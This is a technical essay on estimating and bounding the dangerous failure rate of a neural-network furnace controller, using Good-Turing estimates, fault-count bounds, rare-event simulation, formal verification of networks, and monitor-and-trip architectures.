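A test record contains some information about failures that have not yet happened. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Let failure mode *i* occur at a constant rate λᵢ. The probability that it has not appeared after *T* hours is e^(−λᵢ*T*), so the expected combined rate of all the modes still unseen is

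∑ λᵢ e^(−λᵢ*T*).

The probability that mode *i* has appeared exactly once is λᵢ*T* e^(−λᵢ*T*). The expected number of modes seen exactly once is therefore

∑ λᵢ*T* e^(−λᵢ*T*),

which is *T* times the unseen rate. An engineer can thus estimate the unseen rate by counting the modes seen exactly once and dividing by the test hours.

Suppose a hundred furnaces run the same frozen controller for a total of 300,000 hours and record seven dangerous failures. Four occurred with the door open and one blower down, and the other three each had a different trigger. The total failure rate is about 7/300,000, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Three modes appeared only once, so the estimated rate from modes that have not yet appeared is 3/300,000, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the developers eliminate all four known modes without adding any, they should still expect a dangerous failure about every 100,000 hours.

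The estimate is right on average, which is a weaker guarantee than a confidence bound. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to reports from people testing software before its release. In one simulation, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimated chance that the next report would reveal a new defect averaged 0.293, and the true chance averaged 0.277. But the estimate was at least as high as the truth in only 53% of runs. With 100 reports, this rose to 89%. The "upper bound" in the title therefore holds for the average of many tests, and a developer who runs a single test may well get an estimate below the true figure.

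If the furnace's remaining failure modes are many and individually rare, the number seen once roughly follows a Poisson distribution. An observed count of three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected count of up to 7.8, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour with three such modes would take about 775,000 hours of testing. If the test produces no failures, the estimate is zero, which is not credible, and the engineer has to use the zero-failure bound instead.

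Software testers already use the estimate with fuzzers, programs that feed randomly altered inputs to other software. In an example in *STADS* (2018), a fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs through an image library, and 447 paths through the code had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 × 10⁻⁶. After another twelve hours it had fallen to 8 × 10⁻⁷. These probabilities apply only to the fuzzer's inputs, which are nothing like those in ordinary use. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas say their version needs no operational profile, but this is true only because real users supply the sample.

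### A bound from the number of faults

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, of the British safety consultancy Adelard, reached the same sum from a different direction. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, assume that developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure. A fault with a high rate will probably have shown itself by the end of the test, while a fault with a very low rate contributes little even if it remains. The expected contribution of one fault after *T* hours is λe^(−λ*T*). This is largest when λ = 1/*T*, where it equals 1/(e*T*), so *N* faults together contribute at most

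*N*/(e*T*).

The developers need 10/(e × 10⁻⁵), or about 370,000 hours, to bring the bound down to 10⁻⁵ per hour if there are ten faults, and about 3.7 million hours if there are a hundred.

Bishop and Bloomfield bound the expected rate of the faults that have not yet appeared, and the Good-Turing method estimates the same quantity. The estimate requires a record of repeated and unrepeated failures, whereas the bound requires a number of faults, *N*. Each can be used to check the other. Since the unseen rate is at most *N*/(e*T*), the expected number of modes seen exactly once cannot exceed *N*/e, or 3.7 for ten faults. A test that keeps producing eight or nine such modes casts doubt on an assumption of ten faults.

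Like the estimate, the bound applies to an average. In the worst case, where all ten faults have a rate of 1/*T*, there is a 53% chance that four or more of them survive the 370,000 hours, which puts the actual rate above 10⁻⁵. Bishop and Bloomfield extend the theory to the probability of surviving a further period in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*. By the same reasoning, after the test, one furnace would have at least a 92% chance of running for a year without a dangerous failure.

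The bound has some empirical support. Three versions of a program from an earlier experiment contained 31 distinct faults, and as testers removed them, the time to the next failure was usually longer than the bound predicted. The one time that was far shorter came from a fault that a correction had introduced. In telephone switches, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum, but it fell when customers installed new switches and used them differently. The bound is pessimistic when faults have widely different rates. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if these rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times the actual failure rate. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a less pessimistic bound for rates that follow a log-normal distribution.

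### What counts as one fault in a network

Bishop and Bloomfield treat a fault as a region of the input space, with a failure rate equal to how often inputs fall in that region during use. A network can have such regions, but they are hard to count. An engineer can estimate the number of faults in a hand-written program from its length and from experience with similar code. A network has no lines of code, and its number of fitted weights doesn't indicate how many regions of bad behaviour it has.

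The count also depends on where one region ends and the next begins. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how strongly definitions matter in a related problem, the coverage of training data. The study divided motion-sensor recordings of two people into 1,533 short windows covering 14 activities. Distinguishing the tilt of the sensor as well gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. At each step, more of the same data fell into states with few examples. Under a still finer definition, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

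The furnace estimate can change in the same way. Suppose the engineers decide that the four door failures are different modes because the load and the affected burner differed each time. The number of modes seen exactly once then rises from three to seven, and the estimated unseen rate rises from 10⁻⁵ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, the controller's entire failure rate. In general, if every failure counts as its own mode, fixing the observed failures does not lower the estimate. Counting them separately is the safe choice until the developers can show that one correction removes several failures. They could retrain on three of the door failures and then replay the sensor readings from the fourth. If the controller now handles those readings correctly, treating the four as one mode is reasonable.

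Statisticians have begun to work with similar observations instead of only identical ones. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) proves that an engineer can estimate how often a new observation will resemble one already seen a given number of times, with a worst-case error of the same order as in the classical Good–Turing method. This could help with failures that closely resemble known ones, but it does not cover failures that resemble nothing in the record.

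Bishop and Bloomfield's other assumptions also fit retraining poorly. If a fault must cause *d* failures before developers manage to remove it, the bound becomes *Nd*/(e*T*), so with ten faults and three failures each, lowering the bound to 10⁻⁵ takes 1.1 million hours. Retraining seems to have failed in a real case Koopman describes, where a school district tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that using a single network for the whole driving task makes it harder to find the data that would correct a faulty behavior.

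A correction can also introduce a fault. Bishop and Bloomfield show that a fault introduced at time *t* contributes at most 1/(e(*T* − *t*)) to the failure rate. These faults have little effect in the long run if corrections rarely introduce them. After retraining, however, all *N* faults could be new, so *T* in the bound and the count of failure-free hours both restart from zero.

### Many rare triggers

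Bishop and Bloomfield's theory has a limiting case in which a program has infinitely many infinitely small faults, and testing and fixing it does not reduce the risk. A program with a finite number of faults can come close to this. Suppose a furnace controller has 1,000 triggers, each with a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, for a total of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A test of 100,000 hours reveals about one of them, and fixing it removes a thousandth of the risk. If the same total came from ten triggers of 10⁻⁶ per hour each, the test would also reveal about one, but fixing it would remove a tenth. Halving the risk by fixing each trigger as it appears would take about 690,000 hours of testing with ten triggers and 69 million with a thousand.

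Koopman (2018) makes this argument about self-driving cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. In both cases below, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and the developers drive a billion test miles. The first two rows are Koopman's, and the others follow from the formulas above.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
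| Kinds seen in the test | all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Expected number of kinds seen exactly once | 0.05 | 990 |
| Expected rate per mile after fixing every kind seen | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Bishop and Bloomfield's bound per mile | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the right-hand column, about a thousand successful fixes increase the distance between surprises from a million miles to only 1.01 million. Koopman calls such a distribution heavy-tailed, because rare events make up so much of the total. The bound is useless there because it is 37 times the rate before any fixing. The Good-Turing estimate still works. Nearly every surprise in the test was of a new kind, which is enough for the developers to conclude that their fixes have barely helped.

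The zero-failure bound depends only on the total failure rate, so the heavy tail does not weaken it. Koopman argues against trying to make a bad controller good by testing and repairing it, but this argument is weaker if one repair can remove many triggers. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of Koopman's position paper, suggests generalising from observed road data to whole classes of unusual situations. If the 1,000 furnace triggers fell into ten classes of a hundred, and retraining on one trigger fixed its whole class, retraining on the first trigger found would again remove a tenth of the risk.

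The heaviness of the tail has to be estimated from data. Koopman expects the supply of rare situations on the road to be practically endless, partly because ordinary things combine in new ways. A stop sign on a fixed post and one in a construction worker's hand look similar but require different behaviour. A furnace has far fewer sensors than a car and a more controlled setting, so its tail may well be lighter. The owner can get some idea from the record of failures and near misses. If most of them repeat earlier ones, fixing them is worthwhile.

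### Inputs unlike the training data

People often call neural networks brittle, meaning that they work well within certain limits and break down outside them. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) tested this on five image-recognition networks of the time by degrading 1,000 images in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and blocked patches, at ten levels each. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, though how it fell depended on the network and the kind of damage. Many small blocked patches did more harm than one large patch covering the same area. The paper also cites results for a speech recogniser, which got 3 to 13% of words wrong in read text, 8 to 23% with various accents and 22 to 43% in noisy recordings. Those systems are long out of date, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of current ones.

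A gradual decline in accuracy can also mean a large increase in the dangerous failure rate. If a controller's errors rise from one decision in a million to one in 10,000, its accuracy falls by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to see on a typical chart. If the errors remain equally likely to be dangerous, its dangerous failure rate rises a hundredfold.

More recent work focuses on how much of real use is unfamiliar. Pal and colleagues split a model's overall accuracy into its accuracy in well-supported and poorly supported states, weighted by how often each occurs. By their figure, poorly supported states make up 95% of use, so the overall accuracy depends mostly on states for which there is little evidence. The model may still handle these states correctly, since a network can do so after training only on similar ones. According to Koopman, learned systems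 also tend to be overconfident in such situations, so the furnace controller may give no sign that its output is unreliable.

The same split works for failure rates. Suppose the controller fails dangerously at 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour in familiar states and a hundred times as often in unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar states make up 1% of operating hours, the total is

0.99 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour,

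and half of it comes from that 1%. At a plant where they make up 5%, the total is 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the limit, with the identical controller. Lohn proposes grading inputs by their distance from the training data, from familiar to very far, and setting an acceptable failure rate for each grade according to how often it occurs. Engineers can estimate those frequencies from plant records. To measure the failure rates, they need many hours in states that the furnace seldom enters.

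## Simulation and formal verification

In a simulator, engineers can put the furnace into a rare state as often as they like, and a dangerous failure harms nobody. But the failure rate they measure applies to the real furnace only as far as the simulator is accurate. Formal verification replaces random trials with a mathematical proof that covers every state in a given range. It can rule out whole groups of failure modes, but the proof also applies to a model of the furnace, and it doesn't produce a failure rate per hour.

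### Plain random simulation

Monte Carlo simulation is the simplest method. Engineers draw the conditions for each simulated hour at random from the operational profile and count the hours with a dangerous failure. If the true probability per hour is *p*, the estimate from *N* hours has a relative standard error of about 1/√(*Np*). To reach a relative error of ε, they need

*N* = 1/(*p*ε²)

hours, as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). For a probability of 10⁻⁵ and an error of 10%, this is 10⁷ simulated hours, in which about 100 failures occur. An upper bound of 10⁻⁵ still takes only 300,000 failure-free hours, in a simulator as in a plant.

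Whether 10⁷ hours is too many to simulate depends on the simulator's speed. A hundred processors, each running a simple furnace model 1,000 times faster than real time, would finish in about four days. A detailed model of gas flow and flames that runs only in real time would take a thousand processors about 14 months.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a learned controller on a four-legged robot failed in 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ of simulated trials. On average, it takes about 2,800 trials to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. If the real robot failed at the same rate, 50 trials would have less than a 2% chance of producing a failure.

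### Importance sampling

Engineers can save most of these hours by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability density of a set of conditions *x* in real use, and *g*(*x*) its density in the simulation. *F*(*x*) is 1 if the controller fails dangerously and 0 otherwise. The importance-sampling estimate is

(1/*N*) ∑ *w*(*xᵢ*) *F*(*xᵢ*), with weights *w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*).

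Suppose that in one hour out of 10,000 the door is open while one blower is down, and that the controller fails in a tenth of those hours. The failure probability is then 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the engineers create this situation in half of all simulated hours, each such hour has a weight of 10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁴. The controller then fails in 5% of simulated hours, so 1,900 simulated hours are enough to estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 10%.

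The method goes wrong when the engineers have overlooked a failure mode. Suppose the controller also fails in one in 100,000 ordinary hours, so the true rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Only about 950 of the 1,900 simulated hours are ordinary, so this second failure has about a 1% chance of appearing. In the other 99% of cases, the estimate is close to 10⁻⁵, half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10%. If the second failure appears, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to more than fifty times the true rate. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true rate over many repetitions, but the engineers have only one estimate because they run it once.

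This problem remains even when the weights are limited. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) bounds them with a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of trials from the ordinary conditions. The furnace example already does this, so no weight exceeds 2. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) warn that the estimate can have infinite variance without such a safeguard, and that finite variance does not guarantee a stable result from a fixed number of trials.

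If the engineers alter the conditions at every step of a long history, its weight is the product of all the step weights and can become extremely large. At ten steps a second, a weight of 1.001 per step multiplies to about 4 × 10¹⁵ over an hour. The engineers therefore have to limit the changes to a few critical moments.

The cross-entropy method can also automate the choice of which conditions to favour. It simulates a batch of trials, keeps the most dangerous few percent, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), the estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions. This would apply to a learned controller whose failures have many unrelated triggers.

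### Experiments with importance sampling

O'Kelly and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method in simulated traffic on a two-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway. Neural networks trained on traffic videos drove five of the six cars, and the sixth was under test. A drive counted as dangerous if the car under test came within 0.14 seconds of a collision. From 1.3 million plain simulations, they estimated the probability of this at 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per drive, with a standard error of 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. The cross-entropy method gave an estimate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ from 100,000 simulations, with a standard error of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵.

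Across O'Kelly and colleagues' tests, importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. In this test, however, learning the sampling distribution took another 500,000 simulations, more than the method saved. The researchers also compared the two methods at other thresholds and with a camera-based driving network. Importance sampling gave the lower estimate in seven of the eight comparisons, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, because the comparisons share simulations, but importance sampling would also give lower estimates if it missed some failures.

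Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, achieved a much larger reduction in trials by training the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, the team removed the long periods when other road users behaved as expected and trained only on the dangerous moments. They also drove a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. *TeraSim* (2025), a follow-up project, reports an acceleration of 1,000 to 100,000 times. This factor measures only the reduction in trials, not how closely the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

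In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of rare events produced by AI agents that choose their actions partly at random. They changed the AI model's weights so that it produced a rare event more often, then corrected for the change. They tested the method on more than 300 events that had independent reference estimates, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, the lowest in recent work. The model defines the probability of each action exactly, so they did not have to guess the distribution *f*. If a furnace controller always responds the same way to the same readings, the randomness comes from the furnace, and the engineers have to estimate *f* from plant records.

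### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. For unburnt gas in the furnace, the engineers could set five rising levels of gas concentration, the last of them dangerous, so that a run that has reached one level has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next. They save the state of the furnace whenever a run reaches the first level. They then start many copies from the saved states, with new random disturbances, and count how many reach the second level. After five stages, the estimate is

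0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵.

With *n* independent runs per stage, the squared relative error is about 5 × 0.9/(0.1*n*) = 45/*n*. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 4,500 runs per stage, or 22,500 in total, each lasting at most an hour. In practice the engineers need more runs, because copies of the same saved state share a history and are not independent.

Splitting needs no weights, but it needs a measure that rises before the failure, and a learned controller may fail without warning. Suppose that in one hour out of 100,000 the controller suddenly cuts the air, and the gas rises through all five levels within seconds. The 4,500 first-stage runs have only about a 4% chance of including such an hour. Nearly all the saved states then come from harmless fluctuations, and the later stages explore how those might grow.

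The copies also need something random to make them diverge. If the initial conditions determine the whole hour, engineers can use subset simulation, which varies those conditions slightly at each stage. Lorek and colleagues report that their method outperformed subset simulation, among other methods, in efficiency and robustness.

### Searching for failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes estimating a failure probability from two easier tasks: finding any failure and finding the most likely one. Adaptive stress testing, described in Lee's *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), is a method for the last task. It uses reinforcement learning to control the random disturbances in a simulator and search for the most probable path to a failure. It can be used without knowing how the controller works inside.

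The failure rate includes every path that ends in failure, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path. If the most likely path for the furnace has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour and 10,000 others are about as likely, the total is about 10⁻⁵ per hour. A search that finds no failures does not give an upper bound on the rate, because the program selects its trials instead of drawing them from the operational profile.

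The search can also miss some types of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that it tended to return accidents that no driver could have avoided and to find the same types repeatedly. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a wider range of failures. Engineers can use the failures it finds to choose conditions for importance sampling. Lee also presents a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not another, which would suit comparing the furnace controller before and after retraining.

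### Scenario-based testing

Many developers of self-driving cars test against a catalogue of difficult scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, instead of waiting for them to occur. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) argues that testing every scenario in the catalogue does not show how much risk remains. To get an overall failure probability, developers must estimate the probability for each class of scenario, multiply it by that class's share of real use, and add the results. Without those shares, they cannot tell when they have tested enough.

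Scenario-based testing does not always find the important faults sooner than random testing. Suppose engineers have 10,000 tests and 100 classes of scenario, and the controller's only fault affects 1% of the cases in one class. They would run 100 tests in every class in scenario-based testing, but in random testing the number in each class would depend on how common that class is.

| Share of the faulty class in real use | Random tests in that class | Random testing finds the fault | Scenario-based testing finds it | Failure probability per scenario |
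|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 63% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10⁻³ |

Random testing does worse on the rare fault and better on the common one, which causes a hundred times as many failures.

### The gap between simulator and furnace

All these rates are rates in the simulator. To bound the difference, take any set of possible hourly histories and compare its probability in the real furnace with its probability in the simulator. The largest difference over all such sets is the total variation distance, δ. The histories that contain a dangerous failure form one such set, so

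real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + δ.

Even if the controller never fails in the simulator, this bound supports a claim of 10⁻⁵ only if δ is below 10⁻⁵. Confirming that from field data is as hard as testing the controller directly. The owner would need 300,000 recorded hours with no history that is missing from the simulator just to show, at 95% confidence, that such histories make up less than 10⁻⁵ of real hours.

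The bound assumes the worst case, in which the whole discrepancy consists of failures. Any simulator differs greatly from the plant when the two are compared in detail. For example, if a thermometer takes ten readings a second with independent random errors, and the simulated errors are 1% too widely spread, δ is about 0.8 for an hour of readings, yet this discrepancy may have no effect on safety. The engineers therefore need to compare the simulator with the furnace on the things that lead to failures, and to use what they know about the physics.

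Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure estimates from real and simulated scenarios. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. The first simulator fails this check, and an improved one, with 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, passes. They then run 50,000 scenarios on the improved simulator and obtain an interval of 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval is narrow because simulation makes it practical to run so many trials. The real data alone still give an interval of about 1.8% to 5.0%.

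For a target of 10⁻⁵, the tolerance must be about 2,000 times smaller. At that failure rate, a real sample of ordinary size would contain no failures, so a simulator in which the controller never fails would match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues accept this limitation. They consider a failed check a good indication that the simulator or the sample is faulty, but they argue that trusting a simulator also requires evidence about its physical models and how carefully its developers built it.

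*TeraSim* adjusts simulated traffic until its accident rate matches real crash statistics. This works for human drivers because many of their crashes are recorded. Even a perfect match with human crash statistics would not show that the simulator contains the situations that confuse a neural network. The furnace owner could similarly compare simulated and recorded rates of dangerous but fairly common events, such as drops in air pressure at low fire.

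Structural knowledge can replace the difference δ with a ratio. Suppose the engineers can justify that the simulator understates the probability of any history it covers by at most a factor *k*, and that histories outside its coverage have a total probability *u* per hour. Then

real failure probability ≤ *k* × simulated failure probability + *u*.

With *k* = 10, a simulated rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and *u* = 5 × 10⁻⁶ are enough for 10⁻⁵. This allows the simulator to be wrong by a factor of ten in every detail that matters. The engineers could take the frequency of door openings from plant records and the gas flow at each valve setting from measurements, and simulate only how the controller responds. The hard part is estimating *u*, because physical limits, such as the greatest flow the gas pipe can deliver, exclude only some histories, and the rest require field data or judgement.

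### What a proof about a network covers

A neural-network verifier checks a statement such as "for every combination of readings in which this burner is out, the fuel command stays below 2%" without trying the combinations one at a time. In the most successful approach, the verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates the range each neuron can reach, layer by layer, up to the output. If the output range lies within the limit, the statement holds for every input. The calculated ranges are usually too wide to prove the statement, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

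*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports what thirteen neural network verification tools could do in July 2026.

| Test set | Parameters in each network | Problems solved by the winning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems with 2 to 6 state variables | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
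| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image recognition with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image networks chosen to be hard to verify | not stated | 38 of 60 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its architecture and the range of inputs as well as its size. The VGG-16 problems cover limited changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set is a poor test for false proofs because the winning tool's developers, who had proposed it, had removed most of the problems with counterexamples.

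The tools have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner was among them, with one such case in more than 3,000 answers. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is a further complication because many verifiers model exact arithmetic, while the installed network uses limited-precision numbers.

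### Proofs about the whole control loop

To prove that the furnace stays safe over the next ten minutes, engineers have to combine the network with a model of how the equipment responds, because a correct command at one moment does not ensure safety later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for an experimental system that steers a drone away from other aircraft. Its 45 small networks replace a lookup table a thousand times their size. Once a second, one of the networks chooses between continuing on course and making a weak or strong turn left or right.

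Bak and Tran made the system's task easy by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They divided the collision states into 1.27 million small sets and calculated, for each set, where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the commands the networks would issue. To limit the number of cases, they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid. The system is safe if every path backwards ends before reaching a normal starting position; otherwise, it can cause or fail to prevent a collision.

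They usually found such a path within a minute, and replaying it without the rounding confirmed the collision. In one case the drone was already moving clear of the intruder, but the system turned it back into the intruder's path. When they restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. They found another collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

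Random simulation seldom found these failures. For aircraft whose altitudes were converging, a set of 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 0.07 collisions on average. In 150 million encounters, no collision involved a drone faster than 343 feet per second. Neither the search nor these simulations gives a failure rate in service, because the simulations sampled all speeds and angles with equal probability. An earlier study used realistic encounters and sensor errors and estimated the risk of a near collision at about 10⁻⁴, but could not determine whether the networks or the sensor errors caused the risk.

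The restricted proof applies to the version with rounded inputs. A manufacturer could build the rounding into the product so that its software matches the version in the proof. Bak and Tran suggest this for certification because the method works for networks of any size, as long as they have few inputs.

Camera images have too many inputs for formal verification to handle directly, so researchers replace the camera with a second network that generates images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced the approach for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied it to a car that must brake before an obstacle. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels,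 they proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. With colour images and a more faithful image generator, they had settled over 80% of the cells after 550 hours.

The braking problem has only two state variables. At the same resolution of 100 steps per variable, six variables would produce 10¹² cells, and a furnace with 40 burners has far more than six variables. Akinwande and colleagues also state that their guarantee covers the generated images and no formal result connects these to a real camera. About 35% of the cells have failures, but this is not a failure rate, because a car does not spend equal time in every cell and a failing cell may contain safe states.

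### From a proof to a failure rate

Suppose the engineers prove that gas never reaches a dangerous level in the furnace if sensor errors, draughts and valve delays stay within stated limits. If the proof and its equations are correct, every such failure must involve a broken assumption, so

rate of dangerous gas build-up ≤ rate at which any assumption fails.

The proof rules out every failure in which the controller misjudges a situation within the limits, including failures that nobody has listed. The bound on the dangerous failure rate is then the rate at which conditions exceed the limits, which has to come from plant data. If a draught exceeds its limit once every two years, the bound is 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, even though the controller may cope with most of those draughts.

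Showing that the assumptions fail less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a violation, the same as for the controller itself. But draughts and thermometer errors depend little on which program sets the valves, so years of records from the old program may already supply some of those hours, although they could not count as failure-free operation of the new controller. It is less certain that old records of valve delays still apply, because a learned controller that moves the valves more often may wear them out sooner.

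A wrong equation or a bug in the verifier would undermine the proof for the furnace's whole service life. Such an error has no hourly rate, so the engineers cannot add it to the bound. The possibility of such an error lowers the confidence an assessor can place in the bound, so the proof gives weaker grounds for prior confidence in the controller.

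## Monitors, protection systems and redundancy

A furnace can use a learned controller to save gas and a simpler device to shut off the fuel if the controller fails. Engineers can then base much of the safety case on the simpler device. If the controller fails dangerously at 10⁻⁴ per hour and an independent trip system misses one demand in 100, the hazard rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. Demonstrating the controller's required failure rate then takes 30,000 failure-free test hours instead of 3 million. This reduction depends on the two failing independently, which is usually harder to show than either failure rate.

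### A checker with a fallback

In the Simplex architecture, an unverified controller runs the equipment while a checker monitors it. The checker switches control to a simple, verified fallback controller before the equipment reaches a state from which the fallback could no longer keep it safe. Engineers also call this arrangement doer/checker. The furnace's trip system is a basic version whose fallback is to close the fuel valves.

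Engineers set a monitor's trip limit by working backwards from the hazard. Suppose a furnace's structure can withstand 650 °C and its burners at full power heat the chamber by 20 °C per minute. The thermometer and valves take 90 seconds to respond, during which the temperature can rise by 30 °C, and heat stored in the burners can add another 10 °C. The trip limit can therefore be no higher than 610 °C. Because the calculation assumes the burners stay at full power, the limit holds whatever the controller commands, so the monitor can cover failure modes that nobody has listed.

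A monitor on the controller's outputs can act earlier than one on the state of the furnace, for example by blocking a command to open the fuel valve of a burner that is out. The furnace monitor also detects when a valve doesn't follow a correct command. Neither monitor helps if the hazard doesn't show in its measurements, as with overheating on the far side of the chamber from the sensors.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to automated vehicles, pairing a learned function with a verifiable safety function. Its guarantee assumes that the safety function never fails within its verified range and that the brakes work. The safety function could also use information about which lane an obstacle is in, since an obstacle in the next lane is less urgent. The paper proves that taking such information from the learned software preserves the guarantee, provided the information comes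 from a function independent of the one being supervised. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the lane information itself.

### The arithmetic of two layers

A controller with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour places 0.9 demands a year on the trip system. The trip system is then in low-demand mode, and the hazard rate is the demand rate times the probability of failure on demand (PFD). At 10⁻³ per hour there are about nine demands a year, which puts the trip system in high-demand mode, and multiplying the demand rate by the PFD no longer gives the correct hazard rate for hardware faults.

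Suppose the trip system develops hidden hardware faults at a rate λ, and a test every *T* hours finds and repairs them. A fault stays hidden for half the test interval on average, so the PFD is about λ*T*/2. With annual tests and a PFD of 10⁻², λ is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If demands arrive at a rate *w*, a fault leads to a hazard only if a demand arrives before the next test. Averaging over the interval gives a hazard rate of

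λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−*wT*))/(*wT*)].

This assumes that the first missed demand reveals the fault and the owner repairs it before restarting. Each fault can then cause at most one hazard, so the hazard rate can't exceed λ. In high-demand mode, the trip system's dangerous failure rate therefore replaces the product as the limit.

| Controller's dangerous failure rate per hour | Demands per year | Hazard rate from hidden hardware faults | Hazard rate if the trip system cannot detect 1% of demands |
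|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.09 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 9 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻² | 88 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |

The last column is the simple product, which remains correct for a systematic blind spot because testing the trip hardware doesn't remove the blind spot. If the controller fails at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour and the target hazard rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the trip hardware must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, which is SIL 2. The trip system must also miss no more than one demand in 1,000 because of blind spots, and the combined hazard rate from hardware failures and blind spots must stay within the target.

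### When both layers fail at once

All these figures assume independence. Suppose that one in 100 of the controller's dangerous failures comes from a cause that also disables the trip system, such as a blocked air line that misleads both. At 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, the hazard rate becomes

10⁻⁴ × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

twice the original figure. The independence that IEC 61508-1 requires is meant to prevent such shared causes.

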